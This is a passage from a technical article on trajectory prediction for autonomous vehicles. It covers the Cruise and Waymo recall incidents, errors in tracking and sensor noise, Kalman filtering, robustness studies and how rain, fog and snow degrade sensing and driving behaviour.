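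### The Cruise crash of June 2022

A collision on 3 June 2022 shows the risk when a predictor expects a driver to follow the rules. Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, described the collision in the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

A Cruise car with no one at the wheel was making an unprotected left turn, across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. An oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph (64 km/h), in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. The Cruise software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked hard in the junction to avoid a frontal collision. The other car then left its lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's rear right side.

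Although the lane was good evidence for a turn, the speed made one less likely, because slowing from 40 mph to 5 m/s for a tight turn takes about 50 m at a firm 3 m/s². Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of drivers in such a lane turn right, and that one in 200 of them approaches at this speed, compared with one in ten of the drivers who misuse the lane to go straight. By Bayes' rule, seeing this speed lowers the probability of a turn from 95% to about 49%. If drivers who speed are also more likely to ignore lane markings, style recognition should help a predictor use a driver's speeding to anticipate that they will ignore the markings.

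The police report named the other vehicle as the "party at most fault" because of its speed and its use of the turn lane, but the forecast of its path was still wrong. Cruise acknowledged that in such rare circumstances its software might not correctly predict what a speeding driver who ignores lane markings will do, or might not react quickly enough. A predictor also has to account for drivers who break traffic law.

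Cruise reported this as the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. That is about eight per million turns, but one event is too few to estimate the true rate precisely. If the turns are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 to 45 per million. The count covers only this kind of crash, so it excludes wrong predictions that ended harmlessly.

After the crash, the company stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns and reduced the area where they drove. On 6 July 2022 it installed new software with better prediction on all 80 affected vehicles, then gradually allowed the turns again. The company judged that, with the new software, the car would have taken a different path and avoided the collision.

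## Errors in sensing and tracking

In the June 2022 crash, the Cruise software detected the other car but predicted the wrong path for it. A forecast can also fail because it is based on an incorrect track. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), predictors trained on the cleaned tracks of benchmark datasets often struggle on the road, where errors accumulate from one stage to the next.

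| Error | Common cause | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy position, speed or heading | Distance, limited sensor resolution, bad weather | It starts from the wrong place or points the wrong way |
| Missed detection | A small, distant or partly hidden vehicle | The track has a gap, or the vehicle gets no forecast |
| False detection | A reflection or a misread object | The planner avoids a vehicle that isn't there |
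| Swapped identity | Two vehicles close together | One vehicle's history is attached to another |
| Occlusion | A vehicle or building blocks the view | The tracker has to guess the motion or drop the track |
| Late data | Processing and transmission time | It starts from an old position |
| Sparse data | Infrequent radio messages, dropped camera or lidar frames | Changes of speed between readings go unrecorded |

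*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reports that identity swaps and short tracking gaps tend to cluster where two road users are negotiating priority, which is also where they do the most harm.

### How small errors grow

A constant-velocity forecast puts a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) 90 m ahead after 6 s. If the estimated heading is off by 2°, the forecast ends 90 × sin 2° ≈ 3.1 m to one side, almost a lane's width. If the estimated speed is off by 0.5 m/s, the forecast ends 3 m too far ahead or behind. Either error is enough for a miss under the 2 m rule. An error of 10 cm in the present position shifts the whole forecast by only 10 cm, unless the software also uses that position to calculate speed.

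It often has to. Cameras and most lidars measure where an object is, not how fast it is moving, so the tracker works out speed from successive positions. If each position has an independent random error with standard deviation σₚ, and readings arrive Δt apart, the speed calculated from two neighbouring readings has an error of

$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_p}{\Delta t}.$$

With position noise σₚ of 0.1 m and readings Δt = 0.1 s apart, a velocity calculated from two successive readings has an error of about 1.4 m/s, which becomes a position error of 8.5 m over a six-second forecast. An acceleration calculated from three readings has an error of √6 σₚ/Δt², or about 24 m/s², which is well over twice the hardest braking an ordinary car can manage.

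Comparing positions one second apart reduces the speed error to 0.14 m/s, but it gives the average speed over that second. If the car is braking at 3 m/s², its present speed is 1.5 m/s lower than that average, which adds 9 m to the distance forecast over six seconds. Gadzhiev and Morochko measured the effect of such a delay on recorded vehicles from Argoverse 2. Their constant-velocity forecast had an average error of 4.65 m when it used the last two positions and 8.35 m when it used the mean velocity over the past 5 s. The dataset's tracks were already smooth, so the longer average had little noise to remove and mainly added delay.

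### The Kalman filter

Trackers commonly balance noise against delay with a Kalman filter. The filter stores an estimate x̂ of the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, and a covariance matrix P that describes how uncertain the estimate is. *Learning Vehicle Trajectory Uncertainty* (2022) sets out the two steps that the filter repeats. The predict step moves the estimate forward in time:

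$$\hat{x}^- = F\hat{x}, \qquad P^- = FPF^{\top} + Q.$$

The matrix F holds the motion model. For constant velocity, it adds speed × Δt to the position and leaves the speed alone. The matrix Q, the process noise, allows for whatever the model leaves out, such as braking, so uncertainty grows at this step. When a measurement z arrives, the update step corrects the estimate:

$$K = P^-H^{\top}\left(HP^-H^{\top} + R\right)^{-1}, \qquad \hat{x} = \hat{x}^- + K\left(z - H\hat{x}^-\right), \qquad P = (I - KH)P^-.$$

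Here H selects the quantities that the sensor measures, R is the expected measurement noise, and the gain K sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement.

Suppose the filter predicts that a car is 50.0 m away, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and the detector then measures 50.5 m, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The gain is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.09) = 0.31, so the new estimate is 50.15 m. Its standard deviation is 0.17 m, lower than that of either the prediction or the measurement.

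When Q is large relative to R, the gain is near one and the track follows every reading, including the noise. Lowering Q smooths the track but makes it slower to show that a car has started to brake. *A2RL Vmax* (2026) presents recordings of autonomous racing cars. Its baseline tracker often broke up tracks and swapped identities in high-speed corners, probably because its Kalman filter could not follow such quick changes. Racing is an extreme case, but drivers in ordinary traffic also depart from the constant-velocity model when they brake suddenly or swerve.

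### Noise from onboard sensors and from radio messages

*Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, by Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, is the most direct test of how noisy tracks affect current predictors. V2X (vehicle-to-everything) messages let a car learn about vehicles that its own sensors cannot detect. The sender usually reports an object's position relative to its own, so any error in the sender's satellite positioning also shifts the object's apparent position.

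Salehi and colleagues took five transformer-based predictors trained on Argoverse 2 (DeMo, DeMo++, QCNet, SIMPL and Forecast-MAE) and added two kinds of random noise to the tracks. For objects that the ego vehicle detects itself, the noise has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_S = 0.001 \times d,$$

where d is the distance in metres. The same number applies to position in metres, speed in metres per second and heading in radians. At 35 m, the noise is therefore 3.5 cm, 0.035 m/s and 2°. Detection is certain up to 90 m, becomes steadily less likely out to 140 m, and fails if another object blocks the line of sight. For objects that the ego vehicle cannot detect, the position comes by radio with Gaussian noise of up to 2 m, and up to 5 m in a harder test.

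The table gives the results for DeMo++, which coped best overall.

| Noise | FDE of top-ranked path | minFDE, best of six | minADE, best of six | Miss rate, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70 m | 1.12 m | 0.61 m | 12% |
| Onboard only | 4.20 m | 1.39 m | 0.86 m | 16% |
| Onboard and 0.5 m V2X | 5.50 m | 1.88 m | 1.33 m | 23% |
| Onboard and 1 m V2X | 6.90 m | 2.52 m | 1.82 m | 28% |
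| Onboard and 2 m V2X | 9.03 m | 3.40 m | 2.46 m | 33% |

Onboard noise raised minFDE by 24%, or 0.27 m. Salehi and colleagues call the models relatively robust to this noise, which is true in comparison with 2 m V2X noise. But the increase is more than twice the 0.12 m difference between QCNet and DeMo on the clean test set, so realistic sensor noise could affect prediction error more than the choice between two leading predictors.

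V2X noise harms predictions far more than onboard sensor noise because it is far larger. Onboard noise reaches only 0.14 m at the limit of the sensors' range. With 2 m of V2X noise, SIMPL's minFDE rose to about 5 m, and Forecast-MAE did worst of the five models. Even a few noisy readings can make predictions worse. When the ego vehicle's own sensors had seen the target for more than 90% of its history, 2 m of V2X noise still raised DeMo++'s minFDE by about 37%. These figures apply to a car that relies on other vehicles' reports, and would greatly overstate the problem for one that uses only its own sensors.

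### Filtering the input or retraining the predictor

Salehi and colleagues compared two remedies on DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE. One was cleaning the target's track with a constant-velocity Kalman filter before prediction, and the other was retraining the predictor on tracks with added noise. For the retraining, they drew the V2X noise level at random between 0.1 and 2 m and left the network's design unchanged.

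Retraining worked much better than filtering. With up to 2 m of V2X noise, the retrained models' errors stayed within about 1.2 times their noise-free values. With the filter, errors at 2 m rose to about 2.5 times the noise-free values for DeMo++ and 4 times for Forecast-MAE. At 5 m, which was more noise than either model was retrained on, the retrained models' minFDE was about 1.5 m for DeMo++ and 1.8 m for Forecast-MAE, compared with 3.0 m and 9.8 m with the filter.

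However, the filter's settings put it at a disadvantage. Salehi and colleagues tried several configurations and chose an expected position error of 0.3 m. A rough calculation from those settings gives a gain of about one half, which leaves about 60% of any independent position noise, or 1.2 m out of 2 m. Setting the expected error to 2 m would leave roughly 0.5 m. Because R can change with every measurement, the filter could have used that setting for radio reports and a smaller one for onboard readings. Retraining beat this one fixed filter, but a better-tuned filter could narrow the gap. A retrained predictor might also benefit from filtered input, which Salehi and colleagues did not test.

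### How far synthetic noise resembles real tracking errors

The noise formulas generate the error at each moment independently, so a car's reported position can jump 2 m to the left and then 2 m to the right a tenth of a second later. Real errors tend to last longer. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tracker's filtering carries errors forward, so an error at one moment is likely to persist at the next. Errors in satellite positioning also tend to change slowly.

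Independent noise exaggerates errors in speed and path shape, because a constant offset cancels out when the tracker subtracts one position from the next. But independent noise is also much easier to remove than a constant offset. If the speed is known, independent errors of 5 m in 50 positions average out to about 0.7 m, which helps to explain why the retrained models performed so well. If a sender's position is 5 m off for the whole 5 s history, averaging cannot remove the error, and the forecast will also be about 5 m off unless the error can be detected from the map.

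Da Silva Martins and colleagues tested a more realistic kind of noise. Their errors follow an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which each new error keeps most of the previous one and adds a small random change:

$$n_{t+1} = n_t - \theta\,n_t\,\Delta t + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\xi_t.$$

The constant θ sets how quickly an error fades, σ sets the size of the random changes, and ξₜ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. The range of σ comes from the errors of a real tracker. The table shows the final errors of three predictors on street footage from Oxford. Each predictor took real tracker output as its input, and only the best of its 20 candidate paths was counted.

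| Method | VISTA | MART | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean tracks | 1.77 m | 1.32 m | 1.46 m |
| Trained on clean tracks, with Kalman-filtered input | 0.82 m | 1.20 m | 1.25 m |
| Trained on the tracker's own output | 0.73 m | 1.13 m | 1.15 m |
| Trained on clean tracks with persistent noise added | 0.65 m | 0.89 m | 1.02 m |
| The same, with guidance from a model that sees clean tracks | 0.54 m | 0.77 m | 0.89 m |

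Training with synthetic noise again worked better than filtering, this time on real tracking errors. It also worked better than training on output from the tracker used in the test, possibly because synthetic errors can be varied endlessly, while a recording contains only one set of errors. The type of noise mattered most for VISTA, whose final error was 1.13 m with independent Gaussian noise and 0.65 m with persistent noise. For MART, the difference was only 5 cm. These results are for pedestrians filmed by fixed cameras, so the gains may differ for cars seen from a moving vehicle.

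### Hidden vehicles and lost identities

A vehicle can also disappear from view, which neither kind of noise covers. When a van hides a car, the tracker can either delete the car's track or continue it using only the predict step, which engineers call coasting. The longer the track coasts, the less certain the estimate becomes. A speed error of 0.5 m/s leads to a position error of 1.5 m after 3 s, even if the car does not brake or turn.

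Deleting a track too early also causes errors. *Immortal Tracker* (2021) found that premature deletion caused almost all identity switches in 3D tracking, and that using a simple Kalman filter to keep predicting the positions of undetected objects reduced the switches by 96%. *ADPerf* (2025) examined the effects of early deletion in a complete driving system. When the system fell behind and dropped frames, the tracker removed any obstacle that went undetected for more than a second. The obstacle then reappeared as a new object with no history, so its path was predicted poorly. The mismatch between that path and later detections made the planner recalculate repeatedly until the simulated car froze.

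*HiMAP* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a predictor depends on knowing which detections belong to the same object. The study removed every identity label from the Argoverse 2 histories but kept the accurate positions. QCNet's minFDE rose from 1.29 m to 3.23 m, and its miss rate rose from 16% to 52%. Much of that loss came from giving the network input unlike its training data. Retraining its final stage with past tracks randomly masked reduced minFDE to 1.49 m and the miss rate to 21%.

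Their own system, HiMAP, recovers more of the missing history. For each past moment, it records which lane segments had vehicles on or near them. It then works backwards through these records from a car's present position to reconstruct where the car came from. This reduced minFDE to 1.33 m and the miss rate to 17%, close to QCNet's results with perfect tracking. Xu, Yang and colleagues propose HiMAP as a fallback for the moments after a track breaks. By their figures, QCNet needs 1.3 to 1.4 s of new history before it outperforms HiMAP, and the average vehicle travels 10.7 m in that time.

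The test removes every identity at once, which is more severe than most real failures. However, the predictor still receives an accurate current speed for each car, which Argoverse 2 derives from a smoothed track. A tracker that has just lost a car's identity has no such track, so forecasts after a real failure would probably be less accurate than those in the test.

### Late and infrequent readings

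Vehicles keep moving while software processes a sensor reading. At 15 m/s, a delay of 0.2 s puts a car 3 m from its reported position. *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) argues that perception should therefore predict the state of the world at the time its output will be used. For a short delay, extrapolating at constant velocity corrects most of the position error, provided each reading has an accurate time stamp.

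Readings can also be too infrequent. Vehicles that broadcast their position by radio do so between one and ten times a second, depending on how they are moving and how busy the channel is. Gadzhiev and Morochko tested the effect of less frequent readings by thinning the 5 s histories in Argoverse 2 from 10 Hz (ten positions a second) to 5, 2 and 1 Hz. The table gives the average errors of six-second predictions, again made without maps or neighbouring vehicles.

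| Method | 10 Hz | 5 Hz | 2 Hz | 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 4.40 m | 4.47 m | 4.71 m | 5.09 m |
| Constant acceleration | 10.24 m | 8.05 m | 6.68 m | 5.98 m |
| Network trained at the same rate | 3.11 m | 3.21 m | 3.43 m | 3.75 m |
| Network trained at 10 Hz, gaps filled by interpolation | 3.11 m | 3.12 m | 3.47 m | 4.18 m |

Thinning the history from 50 positions to five raised the network's error by only about 20%. At both 2 and 1 Hz, the network's error on straight motion was about 27% lower than that of the better formula, although Gadzhiev and Morochko had predicted before training that it would lose nearly all its advantage on straight roads at 2 Hz and below. "Straight" includes cars that brake for a junction or pull away from a stop, so the network may have gained by learning typical speed changes, but Gadzhiev and Morochko did not test this. For pedestrians,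 assuming constant velocity was more accurate than using the network at every sampling rate.

Constant acceleration improved as readings became rarer, because an interval ten times longer makes the acceleration error 100 times smaller.

How the software fills the gaps between messages matters more than the message rate. With straight-line interpolation between the received positions, the 10 Hz network predicted almost as well at 2 Hz as a network trained for that rate. When the software instead repeated the last received position until a new one arrived, the error at 2 Hz was 14.89 m, because the car appeared to stand still and then jump forward. Feeding in the sparse positions directly gave an error of 34.02 m, because the network treated half a second of movement as a tenth of a second and so overestimated the speed fivefold. Both errors are far larger than that of a constant-velocity prediction,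 and both arise because the input format didn't match the one the network was trained on, not because information was missing.

The thinned readings still arrived at regular intervals, whereas real messages get lost. In *Context-aware Attention-based Gaussian Mixture Models for Vehicular Trajectory Prediction*, Raftari, Ebrahimi Soorchaei and Fallah (2026) simulated missed detections of pedestrians and cyclists as well as lost messages, which were more likely at long range and on a busy channel. The software replaced each lost message with the sender's last forecast of its own path. The minFDE over six paths rose 28%, from 1.53 m to 1.96 m, in scenes with more than 40 road users, but only 5% in scenes with fewer than 20. The losses affected the histories of neighbouring road users, so the busy scenes show how much the forecast for one car can depend on good data about the others.

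### Predictions from real detector output

Experiments that alter clean tracks can isolate one error at a time, but they leave out how errors combine. In *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023) instead fed the output of real detectors and trackers on the nuScenes dataset into two existing predictors, AgentFormer and LaPred.

Scoring forecasts made from detections takes an extra step, because a detection has no label linking it to a real vehicle. Xu, Chambon and colleagues paired each detection with a real vehicle within 2 m. Their main score, forecasting average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed vehicles, false detections and forecasts that end more than 4 m from the vehicle's true final position. Ordinary displacement errors count only the vehicles that the detector found.

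| Input to LaPred | Forecasting average precision | minFDE of matched vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| True positions and identities | 0.757 | 2.32 m |
| True positions, identities from a tracker | 0.730 | 2.51 m |
| Detections and tracks from MUTR3D, a camera-based system | 0.198 | 3.04 m |

Using a tracker to assign the identities made little difference when the positions were perfect. With real detections, the overall score fell by about three quarters, while minFDE for the matched vehicles rose by only 31%. Most of the loss therefore came from vehicles the system failed to detect. The published tallies imply that MUTR3D missed about 65% of the true vehicle positions. No predictor can make up for these missed detections, and a study that reports only displacement errors would hardly show them.

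MUTR3D dates from 2022 and uses only cameras, so current systems, especially those with lidar, should miss far fewer vehicles. The finding that the two scores diverge will probably stay relevant for longer. Xu, Chambon and colleagues also found that simply fine-tuning the predictors on perception output did not easily close the gap. Retraining worked well in the experiments with synthetic noise, but every vehicle in those experiments still had a track.

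Errors in the map similarly reduce prediction accuracy. LaPred's score fell from 0.760 to 0.302 when it used a map that a network drew from live sensor data instead of the dataset's curated map. Fine-tuning on the network's maps raised the score to 0.499. Training perception and prediction together did not solve the problem either. UniAD, a jointly trained system, scored 0.094, compared with 0.123 for LaPred, when both used the same detections and tracks and had five candidate paths each.

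### Passing the tracker's uncertainty to the predictor

A Kalman filter already calculates how uncertain each position is, but most predictors receive only the position. Without the uncertainty, a car that has just come out from behind a van looks as well measured as one in plain view. Da Silva Martins and colleagues give the predictor two coordinates for each moment, along with their standard deviations and the correlation between them.

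The uncertainty has two parts. One is the detector's error in placing an object. The other is doubt about which detection belongs to the track. If detection k has position μₖ, covariance Σₖ and weight wₖ, and μ̄ is the weighted mean position, the total is

$$\Sigma = \sum_k w_k \Sigma_k + \sum_k w_k(\mu_k - \bar{\mu})(\mu_k - \bar{\mu})^{\top}.$$

Suppose two detections 2 m apart fit a track equally well, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. Along the line between them, the total variance is 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 m², a standard deviation of about 1.04 m. The predictor can then give that reading less weight. A weakness of the formula is that it places the mean halfway between the two detections, where there may be no vehicle.

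Predictors that treat noisy tracks as exact also tend to be overconfident. On the Oxford footage, when VISTA was trained on clean tracks, the regions meant to contain the true position 95% of the time did so only 26% of the time. Training with noise and guidance from the clean-track model raised this to 86%, but much of the gain came from making the regions almost ten times larger.

Adding the uncertainty as an input may not be enough. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues, 2021) found that a network trained in the usual way produced overconfident forecasts even with the tracker's covariance as an input. Standard training scores a forecast by the probability it gives to the true future position, so the score is highest when the forecast is concentrated in a vanishingly small region at that position. Ivanovic and colleagues added a penalty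 for forecasts whose spread differs from the tracker's uncertainty.

Da Silva Martins and colleagues got good results from standard training, without such a penalty, probably because their training tracks contained real errors. A network that puts all its probability in a narrow region incurs a large loss when its input is wrong, so it learns to widen the region for uncertain tracks. A network trained on clean tracks would not learn to do this.

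### The Cruise bus crash of March 2023

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of a city bus. Cruise described the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). The bus was articulated, with a front and a rear section joined by a flexible connection. As it pulled out from a stop ahead of the Cruise car, the car's software detected both sections. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one, and the bus slowed.

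The software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear section would follow it. The car therefore braked too late, although the rear section was in full view and slowing down.

Coasting normally makes tracking more reliable, but here the software prioritized the assumed motion of a hidden object over what its sensors detected. In an invented example, a bus braking from 6 m/s at 2 m/s² travels 9 m and stops after 3 s. A track that coasts at the original speed places the bus 18 m ahead after the same time, so the ego vehicle overestimates the free road ahead by 9 m. A tracker that links the bus's two sections can avoid this error by using the visible rear section to correct its estimate of the front.

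Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January 2023, and it installed a fix on 25 March, two days after the crash. The recall covered 300 vehicles, and Cruise reported no other collisions from the same cause.

### Waymo's two contacts with one towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along the centre turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane beside it. The first Waymo car came up from behind in that lane, and the car's front left side hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo car later hit the pickup in the same way. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and no one was hurt.

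Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports that the company's software wrongly predicted the motion of a towed pickup because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. Vehicle motion models usually assume that a car travels roughly where its wheels point. A towed vehicle goes where the tow truck pulls it, so the forecast can be wrong even when the vehicle's heading is measured perfectly.

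Training with random noise and filtering do little against this kind of error because it doesn't average out over time. To avoid it, the tracker would have needed to treat the two vehicles as a connected pair, or the predictor would have needed to give the pickup's observed movement more weight than its orientation. The assumption stayed wrong for as long as the tow continued, so the second car was exposed to the same error as the first. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024 and filed the recall in February.

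## Rain, fog and snow

Bad weather makes forecasts worse by degrading the sensor readings behind each track and changing how vehicles move. According to *VLM-CASE* (2026), a paper on adapting an automated car's safety margins to its surroundings, field trials consistently show that this combination is a main barrier to automated driving in bad weather.

### How weather affects each sensor

Fog droplets scatter light, which lowers the contrast of a camera image and weakens a lidar pulse. Visibility V is roughly the distance over which light loses 95% of its strength. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the shares left for an object at distance d are approximately

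$$\text{camera contrast} \approx e^{-3d/V}, \qquad \text{lidar pulse} \approx e^{-6d/V}.$$

The lidar exponent is twice as large because the pulse travels out and back. With a visibility of 100 m, a car 50 m away keeps 22% of its contrast, but only 5% of the lidar light remains after the round trip. The droplets also reflect some light straight back, which can produce false returns.

Snowflakes are large enough to show up as separate lidar points. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, estimated that falling snow made up an average of 9% of the points in recordings from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, and 28% in the worst frame. Snow also hides objects and weakens the light they return.

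Cameras also have trouble when water, frost or snow collects on the lens. *RAF* (2026) sorted the 58 sequences in K-Radar, a public dataset of camera, lidar and radar recordings, by image quality. The view was clear in 21 sequences and partly blocked in 28, and in the other nine, rain, fog or snow hid every object.

Radar works much better because its wavelength, about 4 mm in cars, is far longer than a fog droplet is wide. It also directly measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. However, its angular resolution is coarse, and an error of 1° shifts the measured position of a car 50 m away almost 0.9 m to one side.

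### Measured losses in detection

*RADE-Net* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026) compared car detectors on K-Radar. The table gives four detectors' average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed and false detections.

| Sensors (detector) | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar (Voxel-RCNN) | 81.8 | 48.8 | 47.1 | 46.9 | 37.2 |
| Camera and lidar (MixedFusion) | 84.5 | 53.3 | 55.3 | 49.6 | 44.9 |
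| Camera and radar (DPFT) | 55.7 | 63.1 | 49.0 | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| Radar (RADE-Net) | 60.7 | 85.4 | 55.4 | 63.6 | 67.6 |

Lidar was far ahead in normal weather and lost more than half its score in heavy snow. Adding a camera helped only a little. RADE-Net had the best score of the four in every kind of bad weather, but only barely in rain.

Leitgeb and colleagues attribute the rise in the radar's score from 60.7 to 85.4 in fog to differences in the number and distance of the labelled vehicles. Fog itself cannot have improved the radar. Comparing sensors within one kind of weather is therefore safer than comparing one sensor's scores across different kinds.

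RADE-Net's radar scores have limits too. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by 30%, and requiring 50% cuts the overall score from 64.1 to 39.0. For boxes seen from above, the score falls only from 68.7 to 61.6, so most of the loss comes from errors in height, which hardly matter for predicting paths. More seriously, a version trained on four kinds of road user scored 5.4 for pedestrians and 1.5 for bicycles, which reflect radar weakly and are rare in the dataset. Preparing each radar frame also took 1.1 s, too slow for a moving car, although Leitgeb and colleagues had not yet optimised that step.

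Even more strangely, Yang and Bos found that lidar detection improved as snowfall got heavier. They tested five detectors, all trained in clear weather, on 4,100 labelled frames from Michigan, grouped by the amount of falling snow. The trend was the same when they repeated the test with retrained detectors on the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions (CADC) dataset.

Filtering falling snow out of the Michigan data raised average precision by 6.72% on average, but precision still rose with snowfall, so the falling flakes were not the cause of that trend. The better explanation is that cars in the snowier frames returned more lidar points, with a correlation of 0.82 between snowfall and points per car. Shiny paint deflects much of a laser pulse away from the sensor, while a coat of snow scatters light in all directions and makes the car bigger. The result shows that simulations which add only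 falling flakes omit an important effect. Because all the frames were snowy, it does not show that lidar works better in snow than in clear weather.

A detector's settings may also need to change with the weather. Detectors report an object when their confidence exceeds a threshold, and *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that a single threshold, set to miss no more than 20% of objects in camera images, did not meet that target in fog. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather met it, but produced between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image. At the upper end, the planner would have to avoid far more phantom objects than real ones.

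### How weather changes the traffic

Even with perfect tracks, a predictor trained on dry roads would make mistakes in snow because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives on the road.

The most basic change is in grip. With speed v, reaction time t_r, friction coefficient μ and gravitational acceleration g, the stopping distance is

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}.$$

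The table applies this formula to a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) with a reaction time of 1 s. The friction values are illustrative, but their drop of at least half from dry road to snow agrees with *VLM-CASE*.

| Surface | Friction μ | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Total | Braking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.7 | 14 m | 14 m | 28 m | 2.0 s |
| Snow | 0.3 | 14 m | 33 m | 47 m | 4.7 s |
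| Ice | 0.1 | 14 m | 98 m | 112 m | 14.2 s |

The car's total stopping distance on ice is four times that on a dry road. Braking also takes longer than a typical predictor's horizon, so a forecast of six or eight seconds ends before the car stops.

Low grip also changes what can be inferred from a driver's braking. On a dry road, the driver of the car approaching the side street at 12 m/s can slow to 5 m/s for the turn in about 20 m of firm braking. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the car can follow a bend with a radius of 10 m only at about 3 m/s or less, and slowing to that speed takes about 69 m. A car still doing 12 m/s at 40 m from the corner can easily make the turn on a dry road but can't on ice. A predictor without a friction estimate would give some probability to an impossible turn, and none to the car sliding past the corner with its wheels turned.

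Drivers generally slow down and leave larger gaps in rain, fog and snow. In the Intelligent Driver Model, this means a lower desired speed and a longer headway. A style classifier with thresholds set on dry roads could therefore label almost everyone timid, although on ice even a driver who is willing to yield may be unable to stop.

Snow also hides the lanes. *SnowyLane* (2025) presents 80,000 synthetic images for training lane detectors, 60,000 of them with snow at three levels. At the middle level, tyre tracks show through the snow, and at the highest level the markings and asphalt disappear. A stored map still contains the lanes, but drivers who cannot see them may follow the tyre tracks or keep away from snow piled at the roadside. Candidate paths that follow the mapped lane centres would then lie to one side of the vehicles' actual paths.

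### Tests of path prediction in bad weather

Few experiments measure path prediction itself in bad weather. *CARLA-Round* (2026) does, using simulated traffic at roundabouts. Its best predictor, which combines a recurrent network with a graph network that relates nearby vehicles, had an average displacement error of 0.28 m at noon in clear weather. The error was 11% higher on a wet road, 21% higher in light rain and 50% higher (about 0.42 m) in heavy rain. Traffic density had a larger effect, with the error roughly doubling from the lightest to the densest traffic.

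*CARLA-Round* interprets the jump in hard rain as a sign that severe weather fundamentally changes driving patterns. The evidence for this is weak because simulated drivers respond to rain only as programmed. The experiment shows that a change in driving can make prediction harder, but not how much harder real rain makes it.

Tests in bad weather are scarce partly because of how researchers build benchmarks. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, standard benchmarks such as Argoverse test prediction separately from perception, while end-to-end benchmarks score the overall driving and often ignore the forecasts. Bad-weather datasets are also small. The *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020) has 75 sequences covering just over 20 km, recorded on three days in Ontario, whereas Argoverse 2 has 250,000 scenes. DENSE has about 12,000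 samples from the road and 1,500 from a fog chamber, according to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025). Researchers use these bad-weather datasets mainly to test detection.

More experiments measure the ego vehicle's planned path. *GraphWorld* (2026) added artificial snow, rain and fog to nuScenes recordings and measured how often the vehicle would have hit something on its planned path. Its own system was the most robust of those compared, but its collision rate still roughly doubled in all three conditions. Such artificial weather changes only the sensor data. The other cars still drive as they did in the original weather, so the test leaves out longer braking distances and more cautious drivers.

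### Combining sensors

Judging by the K-Radar scores, vehicles could benefit from combining lidar, which is precise in clear weather, with radar, which is resilient in bad weather. *Radar2Plan* (2026) tested whether radar also improves planning. In bad weather, adding radar to cameras reduced the error in the ego vehicle's planned path in 19 of 20 comparisons. The largest reductions were 0.4 to 3.9 m in fog and 4.2 to 14.5 m in heavy snow, depending on the planner. The maximum reductions were slightly larger with radar alone, at 4.7 m in fog and 15.7 m in heavy snow, so a network that combines sensors does not always learn to disregard degraded camera images.

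*Beyond the Camera* (2026) found a similar benefit in forecasting sensor readings, which is a different task from predicting vehicle paths. In fog, a model that used only lidar had an error 4.85 m higher at two seconds than a baseline that repeated the last reading. Adding a camera and a thermal camera cut the lidar model's error by 6.32 m, enough to beat the baseline. At close range, however, where a car most urgently needs to avoid objects, the combined model's error was 0.67 m higher than the baseline's across all conditions.

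### Training for bad weather

Training on bad weather should help a predictor learn how people drive in it, but the evidence so far comes from perception and planning. That evidence suggests that more data cannot fully replace lost sensor information. In *Beyond the Camera*, fog made up 23 of the 35 training sequences and clear weather only five, yet the thermal model clearly beat its baseline in clear weather but not in fog.

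Filtering falling snow out of the data improved detection in the Michigan recordings but made almost no difference on CADC, which has a coarser lidar and lighter snow. Yang and Bos suggest that CADC had too few snow points to disrupt the detectors much, even though they were trained on filtered data.

Another approach lets the software keep adjusting itself while the car drives. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested this on systems that turn camera images into a planned path. In severe artificial fog, adaptation recovered 57.6% of the lost path accuracy but reversed only 23.3% of the increase in collisions. In snow, which did the most damage of the three visual disturbances tested, it recovered 26.0% of the lost accuracy and reversed 19.9% of the increase in collisions.

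### Slower driving and limits on operation

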